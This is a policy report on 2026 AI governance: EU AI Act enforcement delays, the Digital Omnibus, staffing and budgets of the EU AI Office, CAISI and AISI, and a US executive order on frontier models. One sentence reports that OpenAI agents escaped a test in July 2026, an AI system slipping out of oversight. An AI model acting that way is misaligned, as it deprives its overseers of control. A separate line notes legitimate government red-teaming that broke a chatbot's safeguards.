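Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name both kinds of authority. The European Commission wrote to at least one government beforehand to stress the date. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, an academic study, found that most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. In mid-September, Euronews (2025) reported that Ireland, which had named about 15 authorities, was among the few countries that were fully ready.

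Later counts differ because they measure different things. The Commission lists each country's "single point of contact", the market surveillance authority that deals with Brussels and the public. Marcelin counted eight on that list in March 2026. An April version, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, shows that three of the eight still awaited a final national decision. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, counts a country as complete only if it has named both kinds of authority. The latest figures come from the Russian site 72news.ru's summary of a Politico report, *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), which is a weaker source than the others.

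| Date | Source | Settled | Partly settled or provisional | Nothing named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | European Commission (contact points) | 5 | 3 | 19 |
| 17 June 2026 | Future of Life Institute (both authorities) | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| November 2026 | 72news.ru, after Politico | 11 (by subtraction) | 10 | 6 |

The sources also disagree about particular countries. The June count lists Hungary as complete, citing a government decree, but the November count lists no authority there. The June count also lists Denmark as complete because of a law in force since August 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper article from August 2026, reports that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor. The totals could therefore be wrong by a few countries, but they still show that only about a third of member states had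 met the previous summer's deadline, which applied to all 27, by six weeks before the second deadline of 2 August 2026, when high-risk enforcement was originally due to start.

The Commission warned late governments on its website that it might open a formal infringement procedure, which can end in the EU's Court of Justice. It uses this procedure freely in other policy areas. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* describes one round of letters, sent to all 27 states over rules on industrial pollution and to 26 over gas markets. That round concerned directives, which states must write into national law, so it would not normally have covered the AI Act. But in November 2026, fifteen months after the deadline, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, was still asking the Commission to start proceedings over the missing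 AI authorities.

### From "no pause" to new dates

On 3 July 2025 the heads of nearly 50 large European companies asked in an open letter for a two-year pause, or "clock-stop". The request covered the AI Act's duties on both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules*, a Reuters story, names Alphabet, Meta, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML among the firms that had urged the Commission to delay the Act by years. Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) reports that several governments also wanted a pause.

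Regnier answered the next day that there would be "no grace period" and "no pause", because Parliament and the member states had written the dates into the Act and the Commission's job was to enforce it. In the same answer, he mentioned a "simplification omnibus" due later that year. The Commission cannot suspend a law, but it can propose an amendment, and his legal argument did not rule that out.

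A reporter also asked him about an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had reportedly said that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. If the standards were coming in summer 2026, as the reporter believed, her position already implied a postponement to summer 2027.

The Commission's denials that it would delay the AI Act became narrower in autumn 2025. Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025) reports that in September Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told members of the European Parliament that an "overall moratorium" was not on the table. This left room for a partial delay, which the Commission proposed on 19 November. It cited delays in designating national authorities, a shortage of bodies to assess products, and missing standards and guidance, and warned that these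 problems could significantly raise compliance costs.

The proposal would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the standards. The duties for stand-alone systems would have begun six months after the Commission declared that enough support was available, and those for products twelve months after. Without a declaration, the duties would have begun on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the declaration and turned these latest possible dates into fixed start dates. This gave companies certainty, but the duties will not start earlier even if the standards are finished ahead of time.

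Negotiators reached agreement in May 2026. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, "the very last minute" according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. White & Case explains that lawmakers had separated the AI amendments from a wider package on data and privacy so that the amendments would take effect before 2 August. They entered into force 250 days after they were proposed. The wider package was still under negotiation.

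### What moved and what stayed

The Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), changed some dates and left others alone.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties by the AI Office | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
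| Duty to tell users that they are talking to an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI tools that make child abuse images or fake intimate images | None | 2 December 2026 |

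The postponement can also exempt some systems from the high-risk duties indefinitely. Under the original Act, high-risk systems already on the market when the duties began were exempt unless their design later changed significantly. The Omnibus keeps this exemption and moves its cut-off to the new dates. It also clarifies that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in 2027 may therefore escape duties that would have applied to it under the old timetable, unless its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

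Some changes narrow the high-risk rules. The Omnibus tightens the definition of a safety component, so that software which only assists users or improves performance is less likely to count as one. It also moves machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime and requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the law on machinery by August 2028. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI, and now have to take measures that support that understanding. These changes reduce the Act's scope and strength, so they count as hollowing out, although the machinery change will remove little if the equivalent rules arrive on time.

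The Omnibus also strengthens some oversight of the largest AI companies. It gives the AI Office sole supervision of most AI systems developed by the same company or group as their underlying general-purpose model, and of AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. When it investigates those systems, the Office can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate.

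### Whether companies could have complied

The companies had practical reasons to want a delay. A provider that guessed in early 2026 what the Act required might have had to redesign its product and rewrite its documents once the standards appeared, and it risked a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover if it guessed wrong. Small firms are less able than large ones to pay lawyers to make a defensible guess. Many countries also had no authorities in place, so two firms selling the same product could have faced quite different treatment depending on where they were based.

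Governments made the same argument. In June 2025 Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, called for a pause and complained that the Act would take effect without common standards. The lawmakers who passed the Omnibus accepted this reasoning. Its preamble says that the delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that keeping the original date would have raised costs unjustifiably.

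Few providers would have found it impossible to comply without finished standards. Some biometric providers might have been unable to find a notified body, but most other providers of stand-alone systems could have assessed their own products against the text of the AI Act, at greater cost and with less certainty. Makers of medical devices and other regulated products depend more heavily on notified bodies, but their duties were not due until August 2027. The evidence supports some delay for particular groups better than one long delay for everybody. Lawmakers could also have started the duties on time and suspended fines until the standards arrived, which would have removed much of the legal risk while still making companies begin the work.

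### The charge that the delay rewarded lateness and lobbying

Civil-society groups saw the postponement as a reward for those who had missed their deadlines and for the companies that had lobbied against the Act. European Digital Rights and more than a hundred other organisations called the whole digital package, which also covered privacy law, the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. The postponed duties are meant to protect people such as job applicants rejected by an algorithm, who had no part in delaying the standards. They will wait sixteen months longer for protection, and some will not get it even then because existing systems are exempt.

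Governments' behaviour supports the charge that the postponement rewards lateness. Member states that failed to name authorities helped to create one of the reasons for postponement, then voted on it in the Council. Sweden, whose prime minister had objected to the missing standards, had still only proposed its own authorities a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute. ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports that the responsible minister, Liisa Pakosta, blamed Estonia's delay partly on the EU's decision to amend its AI laws, which delays in naming authorities had helped to justify. She expected the necessary decisions at the start of the next parliament's term, after the election due in March 2027.

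The evidence that lobbying caused the delay is more mixed. The companies publicly asked for a delay, and the Commission proposed one four and a half months later, but the standards were late regardless of the lobbying. The companies had asked for two years on both sets of duties. They got sixteen months for stand-alone high-risk systems, twelve for regulated products and nothing for general-purpose models, which suggests that the Commission was not just looking for a pretext to please them.

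Like the high-risk rules, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models relied on supporting guidance, in this case a code of practice that sets out how developers can comply. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. The Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began, and kept the start date. Late guidance therefore does not force a postponement by itself. However, the code concerned a small number of developers and a single enforcer, while the high-risk rules reach thousands of businesses and depend on authorities in 27 countries.

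It should become clearer before December 2027 whether the postponement was a good-faith attempt to finish the standards first. If Virkkunen was right that companies need a year after the standards are final, the standards had to be final by 2 December 2026 for companies to be ready by the first new date. The preamble to the Omnibus says that the Commission should have the supporting material in place "in due time", but a preamble imposes no enforceable duty. Another postponement on the same grounds would be much harder to defend, since the Commission and the member states now know what is missing. The argument for delay can also be tested in Colorado, which postponed its own act on high-risk AI.

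### What this means for frontier models

The Omnibus is not evidence that Europe has hollowed out its regulation of frontier AI. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the AI Office could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026, as planned. National governments' failure to name authorities does not hinder this enforcement, because only the Commission supervises the models.

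The original Act gave model developers a year between the start of their duties and the start of enforcement, and it gave models on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. Legislators agreed to both periods in 2024, so neither is a later retreat from the Act. The AI Office's limited resources would be a better argument for hollowing out. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July 2026.

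The delay to the high-risk rules still affects frontier AI indirectly. If a company builds a hiring tool on a frontier model, the model's developer must follow the general-purpose rules now, but the duties specific to hiring tools do not begin until December 2027. The general-purpose rules address very large-scale risks from the model and do little for an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects.

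### Whether European rules keep models out

The argument about dates draws on a broader claim that strict rules lead companies to withhold their best models from Europe. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, tested part of this claim in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. Its researchers compiled a list of 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared availability in the EU and Britain with that in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each difference.

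Companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. Meta did so most often, with about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain. The researchers attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law and especially its rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or video seemed to face more obstacles than text-only models. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, so the researchers attributed the difference in rates to the EU enforcing its law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applies to AI.

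The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked any release. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the general-purpose duties covered only the last ten months of the data and the AI Office could not yet enforce them. The study also cannot show whether the high-risk duties would have kept products out, since those duties had not begun and apply more to particular uses than to the release of a model.

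The percentages are also a poor measure of how much Europeans lost, because they count a minor release the same as a major one and a short wait the same as a permanent absence. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's leading model in early 2024, while the model ranked as the most capable available. European software developers, however, could use it through its programming interface from the first day. Britain never had to wait for the top-ranked model. The judgements about causes are tentative, because companies rarely publish their full reasons and may prefer to blame a regulator for a product that was not ready. The report has not gone through formal peer review.

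Delays became less common, and the researchers found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026. Some of the most capable systems of that period went only to selected organisations. American export controls also led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable, which had been widely available, and the restricted version of Claude Mythos. The researchers suggest that American national security policy may now limit European access more than European regulation does.

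## Money and staff for the bodies that oversee AI

A government can hollow out an AI rule without changing its text by not paying for the skilled staff needed to enforce it. A company has less reason to obey the law if it doubts anyone will check its work. Officials must be able to judge whether the tests behind a developer's safety report were any good and, if they were not, prove it well enough to defend a fine in court. The EU AI Office began enforcing its rules for frontier models with only 36 people in its evaluation unit.

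### What a fine is worth when inspectors are few

Economists who study law enforcement use a simple condition for when a fine deters. A company that cares only about money complies when

*p* × *F* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that the regulator catches and sanctions the company, *F* is the penalty, and *G* is what the company gains by not complying. The statute caps *F*, and *p* depends largely on the regulator's money and staff.

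Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives the AI Act's maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models as 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. He also reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise these models. The example below applies the 3% ceiling to an imaginary developer, first with the evaluation unit's 36 staff and then with 160. Everything else in it is an assumption:

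- The developer has a turnover of €20 billion, so the maximum fine is €600 million.
- Skipping a safety duty is worth €100 million to it, in testing costs saved and an earlier release.
- Half the staff are free to investigate, while the others write guidance and answer companies' questions.
- One thorough investigation occupies 12 people for a year.
- The duty applies to 15 developers, and the office picks among them at random.
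- If the office investigates a developer that has broken the rule, there is a one-in-two chance of the maximum fine.

| | 36 staff | 160 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Staff free to investigate | 18 | 80 |
| Investigations a year | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| Chance that the office investigates this developer | 10% | 44% |
| Chance of a fine (*p*) | 5% | 22% |
| Expected fine (*p* × *F*) | €30 million | €133 million |
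| Gain from breaking the rule (*G*) | €100 million | €100 million |

Breaking the rule is worthwhile when the oversight body has 36 staff, but not when it has 160. The threshold is 120 staff, though different assumptions would change it substantially.

More staff would not always be enough to deter a breach. If the Commission usually imposed a fifth of the maximum fine, the expected fine would be €6 million or €27 million, and the developer would profit from the breach in both cases. If the gain exceeded €600 million, about eleven days of this developer's turnover, even a guaranteed fine would not deter it. A company that expects an early release to win it a market might value the lead at more than that. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost far more than a fine, but officials would first have to establish a breach or a serious risk.

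Staff numbers matter most where outsiders cannot see a breach. Anyone can check whether a developer has published the required summary of its training data, and a few officials can write to all those that have not. The AI Office did this in August 2026, when it sent formal requests to more than 30 companies, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It is much harder to check that a developer has properly tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, because officials may have to repeat the tests.

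Good tips from insiders can make up for some of the missing inspectors by helping officials choose which companies to investigate. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers in the industry.

The relevant *p* is also the company's own estimate, which a regulator can raise by acting early. Christoph's example is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened a case against X. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission using its powers. However, the Commission's team for that law was larger and had years of experience from competition cases.

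Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers, told Soares that the first three to six months of AI Act enforcement would probably set the tone for years (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

### Three bodies of very different size

The number of people who oversee frontier AI in Brussels is hard to establish. In August 2026 a Commission official put the AI Office's whole staff at about 145, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish article. Most of them work on things other than frontier AI, since the office has well over a hundred tasks. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units that do most of the enforcement. One unit handles regulation and compliance. The other, which had 36 staff in July, examines how developers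 of the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. By late September it had about 40, according to a New York Times report that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

AISI, the British institute, is considerably larger. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, puts its staff at about 250, about 90 of them technical. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article from May 2026, says "roughly 100 employees". The figures would be consistent if the lower one excluded administrators and policy staff, but the article does not say whether it does.

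CAISI, the American centre, has the smallest budget of the three. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The British figure in the table comes from Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column.

| | EU AI Office | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | €46.5 million (reported autumn 2025) | $10 million a year (fiscal 2024 to 2026) | About £66 million a year (September 2026) |
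| All staff | About 145 (August 2026) | – | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Specialists | 36 in the unit for the most advanced models (July 2026) | – | About 90 technical staff (August 2025) |
| Pay | $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed (autumn 2025) | Well below private pay (July 2026) | Above usual civil service pay (autumn 2025) |
| Posts to fill | About 40, opening during 2027 (August 2026) | Permanent director (November 2026) | – |
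| Known departures | At least two people, to AISI (2025) | Two directors (April to summer 2026) | – |

The budgets are not strictly comparable. Transformer compares the AI Office's €46.5 million with the £100 million AISI started with in 2023, and neither is a yearly figure. AISI also spends its money on research, while the AI Office has to administer a statute.

### Who asked for money in Washington

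The White House has tried to shrink NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, but has also asked Congress for more money for CAISI. NIST's total budget does not show this difference.

CAISI, the centre that tests frontier models, received $10 million in each of the three fiscal years to 30 September 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) confirms the figure for 2026 and puts NIST's total spending on AI at $55 million. The statement explaining the appropriation, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, sets aside "no less than" $55 million for AI at NIST but "up to" $10 million for CAISI, so Congress did not guarantee the centre a minimum.

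In April 2026 the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget by $16 million, to $27 million, for fiscal 2027. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, sets out how CAISI would spend the increase. About $11 million would pay for evaluating American and foreign AI systems, including for threats to national security. Another $5 million would go to research and publishing evaluations of frontier models, although CAISI stopped publishing its work later that year. The request would also pay for 34 new AI posts at NIST.

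At the hearing Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI could use more resources. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored a bill to make the centre permanent, thought it would eventually need about $100 million a year, ten times its budget. His bill would authorise $20 million, less than the White House had requested. He had offered and then withdrawn an amendment to raise this to $100 million, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, said she would have supported the amendment. Even if the bill becomes law, Congress must still appropriate the money separately.

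Judging by requests for funds, CAISI's lack of money in 2026 does not look like a White House plan. The science adviser, the bill's sponsor, Obernolte, and the senior Democrat all wanted CAISI to have more. Yet in November its budget was still $10 million a year. People can agree that an office needs more money without committing to a figure, and because Obernolte was unsure of the right amount, his bill included only one-fifth of his own estimate.

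### The cuts that Congress refused

NIST's overall budget was disputed more openly. For fiscal 2026 the White House asked for $325 million less than in 2025, but a House panel proposed an increase of nearly $123 million, MeriTalk reported. The final law gave NIST $1.85 billion. Its research and services account received $542 million more than the White House had requested, according to Doubleday's *Lawmakers boost funding for NIST after proposed cuts*. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* describes a similar outcome across science budgets, which both parties claimed as a success.

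That figure overstates how generous Congress was to NIST. The House committee's briefing shows that $405 million in the research account was for one-time projects chosen by members of Congress. Without those projects, the account fell from $857 million in 2025 to $844 million in 2026, so NIST's laboratories had slightly less to spend even though the agency's total budget rose by 60%.

The White House proposed a budget of $854 million for NIST in fiscal 2027, a reduction of $993 million. MeriTalk reports that the White House accused NIST of focusing on a "radical climate agenda" and promoting diversity. The total overstates the cut, because about $663 million of it came from one-time projects that would have ended anyway. Another $175 million came from closing a programme that advises small manufacturers, and the remaining $155 million or so came from cuts to research and buildings.

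Within the smaller total, the administration wanted to raise AI spending by $17 million and cut quantum research by $28 million and biotechnology by $19 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee again went above the request, with a bill that would give NIST $1.1 billion, according to the committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

An agency may not manage to spend all the money Congress approves for it. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by NIST officials in June, lists a stage at which the executive branch reviews the agency's spending plan for the year. A long review could leave NIST too little time to hire before the money expires. The presentation does not show that the White House held any money back, so unspent funds are only a possible cause of NIST's staff shortage.

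### Staff who left anyway

NIST lost staff even though Congress had refused the proposed cuts. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reports that the agency had lost more than 700 positions since President Trump returned to office in January 2025, through measures such as resignations and deferred departures. Its Information Technology Laboratory, which works on computer standards and testing, had lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, leaving 289.

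President Trump also froze federal civilian hiring on his first day back in office. A freeze makes it harder to replace people who leave, but the NIST officials did not cite it as the reason for their staff losses. There is better evidence that staff left because the administration encouraged them to. Legislators who defend an agency's budget may not protect its staff, because the executive decides how hard to press people to leave and how quickly to replace them.

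The laboratory's director, Kevin Stine, did not ask for more money or staff at the meeting where he gave these numbers. He said the agency would prioritize emerging technologies and the administration's aims, and "adequately resource those". AI would presumably benefit, so the loss of 700 posts does not show how much NIST's work on frontier models suffered.

Output can also improve while staff numbers fall. The part of the laboratory that checks the encryption in products the government buys had cut its queue from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months. David Hawes, who manages that programme, said it had done so despite the departures and would have been much further ahead without them.

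### A centre without a permanent director

CAISI had particular trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns as director and removed him within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites the Washington Post's explanation that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, who had been an energy official in the first Trump administration, resigned after three months.

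The Commerce Department told Axios' *Scoop* that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that it expected to name a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director. In November CAISI still had no permanent head. If the department always planned for Fall to leave, it had three months to find a successor before he went and did not have one ready.

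The centre has also changed its name twice. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, the administration removed "safety" from the name in June 2025 to signal a shift towards innovation and standards. In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials anonymously told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff will soften its findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money.

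Obernolte argues that CAISI should be put into law because it would be unhealthy for each administration to set up a new agency. A statute would protect the centre's existence but would not by itself give it a director or a larger budget.

### Slow hiring in Brussels

The AI Office, by contrast, wanted to hire but could not do so quickly. Transformer reported that it had just over 125 staff in autumn 2025 and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. If the Commission official's figure of 145 counts the same people, the office was still about 15 short of its target seven months after the deadline.

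Senior posts stayed empty too. In autumn 2025 the safety unit had no head and the office had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser. If this is the same job, it was vacant for all or nearly all of the first year of the duties for general-purpose models.

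The delays have several causes. Hiring takes months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, described an unwritten political wish for a spread of nationalities. Fixed pay scales leave managers little room to make a better offer. Most of these documented obstacles predate the AI Act, and they suggest incapacity within the office more than a plan to weaken it.

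The Commission's own staffing plans were also modest. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 people, far more than the Commission had proposed. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a shortage caused by the Commission not asking for enough staff.

The Commission announced more recruitment as enforcement began. AP reported on 31 July 2026 that the AI Office was expanding by 38 people. Politis, citing a recruitment notice for the two enforcement units, says about 40 posts should open during 2027. The two reports may describe the same recruitment drive. If so, many of the new staff will start well after the enforcement powers take effect.

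If nobody leaves, the extra 40 would bring the two units to about 111 people. The Commission could still reach Pour Demain's minimum of 160 by its 2030 deadline. But the office's work has grown, since the Digital Omnibus also put it in charge of many AI systems that companies build on their own models. A panel of 60 outside experts, which had held its first meeting by August, can help with evaluations.

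Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, warned in the Dagens PS article against spending all the office's resources on cyberattacks and loss of control, because the law covers a much wider range of risks. Her concern is fair, but with about 40 people working on the most advanced models, the office could hardly examine every serious risk at every developer, whatever its priorities.

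Extra staff cannot fix a gap in the law either. The New York Times report noted that the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the office could act over the OpenAI agents that escaped a test in July 2026.

### Whether salaries explain the shortage

Governments can reply that they have not withheld resources and that qualified staff are hard to hire. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and the companies that build them pay far more than a civil service can. Transformer reports that technical staff at the leading companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year, about ten times the top of the AI Office's advertised range. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said the office's salaries would be good in almost any other field. Kratsios gave Congress the same explanation for why CAISI struggles to hire, and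 suggested recruiting experts for limited "tours of duty".

AISI has managed to hire even though it competes for staff with the same companies, in the city where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. Geoffrey Irving came from DeepMind, and Jade Leung had worked at OpenAI. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. He leads a team that attacks models to find their weaknesses, and it broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety tests, and it published its findings six days after the model's announcement.

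Britain achieved this without matching the companies' salaries. It let AISI pay more than usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said the government had also deliberately freed it from much of the normal bureaucracy.

The British government also kept increasing AISI's funding. AISI began with £100 million in 2023 and received £240 million in 2025, and in October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The latest sum is nearly twice what AISI spends in a year. Ministers expanded the institute during the same two years they failed to introduce the bill that would have given it a legal right to test models.

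The comparison with Britain has limits. Some researchers may prefer AISI because it does research, while the AI Office has to build legal cases. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said the pool of European AI experts is very small and many prefer London or Paris to Brussels. The Commission also cannot copy every British method by itself, because EU law sets the pay scales and the citizenship rule, and Parliament and the Council would have to vote to change them.

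Better pay would cost little, however. If the 160 staff Pour Demain recommends all earned $120,000, the top of the advertised range, their salaries would total $19 million a year. Doubling every salary would add another $19 million. Christoph estimates that a maximum fine on Alphabet alone would exceed €9 billion. The AI Office may be unable to pay more under the present rules, but the institutions that make those rules could afford to change them. High industry salaries make hiring difficult, but AISI's record suggests that a government willing to make exceptions can overcome much of the difficulty.

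Salaries explain even less about CAISI. Competition from the laboratories can leave funded posts empty, but it does not explain why Congress gave the centre the same $10 million three years in a row. If the Washington Post's account is right, the administration had found a director who had worked at a frontier laboratory, then dismissed him because he had worked at that laboratory.

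## Voluntary agreements and executive orders in place of law

Even with more money and a permanent director, CAISI could not make a developer hand over a model or fix a fault that its tests had found. AISI has the same limit, so both depend on the companies' consent. The Trump administration took that approach further in 2026, with an executive order on advanced AI in June and an accord with six companies in September. That year the administration also used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to new models, so it had some power over developers even without an AI statute.

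### What each instrument can do

An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies. A president can use one to tell an agency to test AI models, but needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to impose duties on private companies. A voluntary agreement applies to companies directly, but only for as long as they choose to keep it.

| | Statute | Executive order | Voluntary agreement |
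|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | The companies and agencies it names | Federal agencies | Nobody, in law |
| Who can enforce it | Regulators, prosecutors and courts | The president, over his own officials | Nobody, though a company that breaks its word may lose goodwill |
| Who can end it | The legislature, by passing another law | This president or the next, with a signature | Either side |
| What the public sees | The text, and any reports that the law requires | The text, but often not what agencies produce under it | Whatever the parties choose to publish |
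| How long it lasts | Until repeal or a fixed expiry date | Until a president revokes it (under 15 months for order 14110) | As long as it suits both sides |

Existing laws can make a voluntary commitment partly enforceable. If a company tells customers that an outside auditor has checked its models when none has, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can treat the claim as deception. A company can avoid that risk by promising less, or by announcing that it no longer follows the commitment.

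### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed executive order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after shelving an earlier version in May. Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defence of government computers and of services such as rural hospitals and local utilities. Under Section 3, which covers frontier models, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then let the government examine them for up to 30 days before they give other trusted partners access.

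Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still comply. The May draft had allowed up to 90, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, and both versions ruled out a compulsory licence. The tests also cover only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but had mediocre hacking ability would fall outside the scheme.

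The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies further gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, officials could set the criteria too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find the risks. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray, gives the order more weight. It describes the scheme as "voluntary in form" but the classified tests and the review period as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. This slightly overstates the change, since CAISI was already testing unreleased models. But the order did bring in the NSA and the Treasury, which have far more influence in Washington than CAISI, a small office in a standards agency.

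The order set nine tasks, eight of them with deadlines.

| Task | Lead | Due | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July | Little, as the order names no product |
| Prioritise the cyber defence of military systems | Secretary of War | 2 July | Little, for the same reason |
| Issue directives to protect civilian agencies and widen access to defensive tools | Homeland Security, through its cyber agency, CISA | 2 July | Any directives that CISA publishes |
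| Form a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws | Treasury | 2 July | Whether it exists and who has joined |
| Look for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws | White House budget office | 2 July | Little, as the order requires no published answer |
| Widen the hiring of cyber specialists | Federal personnel office | 1 August | Recruitment notices |
| Set up classified tests and a threshold for covered models | NSA, with Treasury and CISA | 1 August | Nothing, unless officials declassify it |
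| Design the voluntary framework for early access | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August | Little, as the government has kept it private |
| Prioritise prosecutions for hacking with AI | Attorney General | None | Court cases |

Few of these tasks leave a public record of completion. The Congressional Research Service's briefing, published a week after the first deadlines, listed the tasks but did not record whether any agency had finished one. Trade press reported that agencies missed the 1 August deadlines. The delay to the voluntary framework seems to have been trivial. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials about it at the White House on Tuesday 4 August, three days after the deadline.

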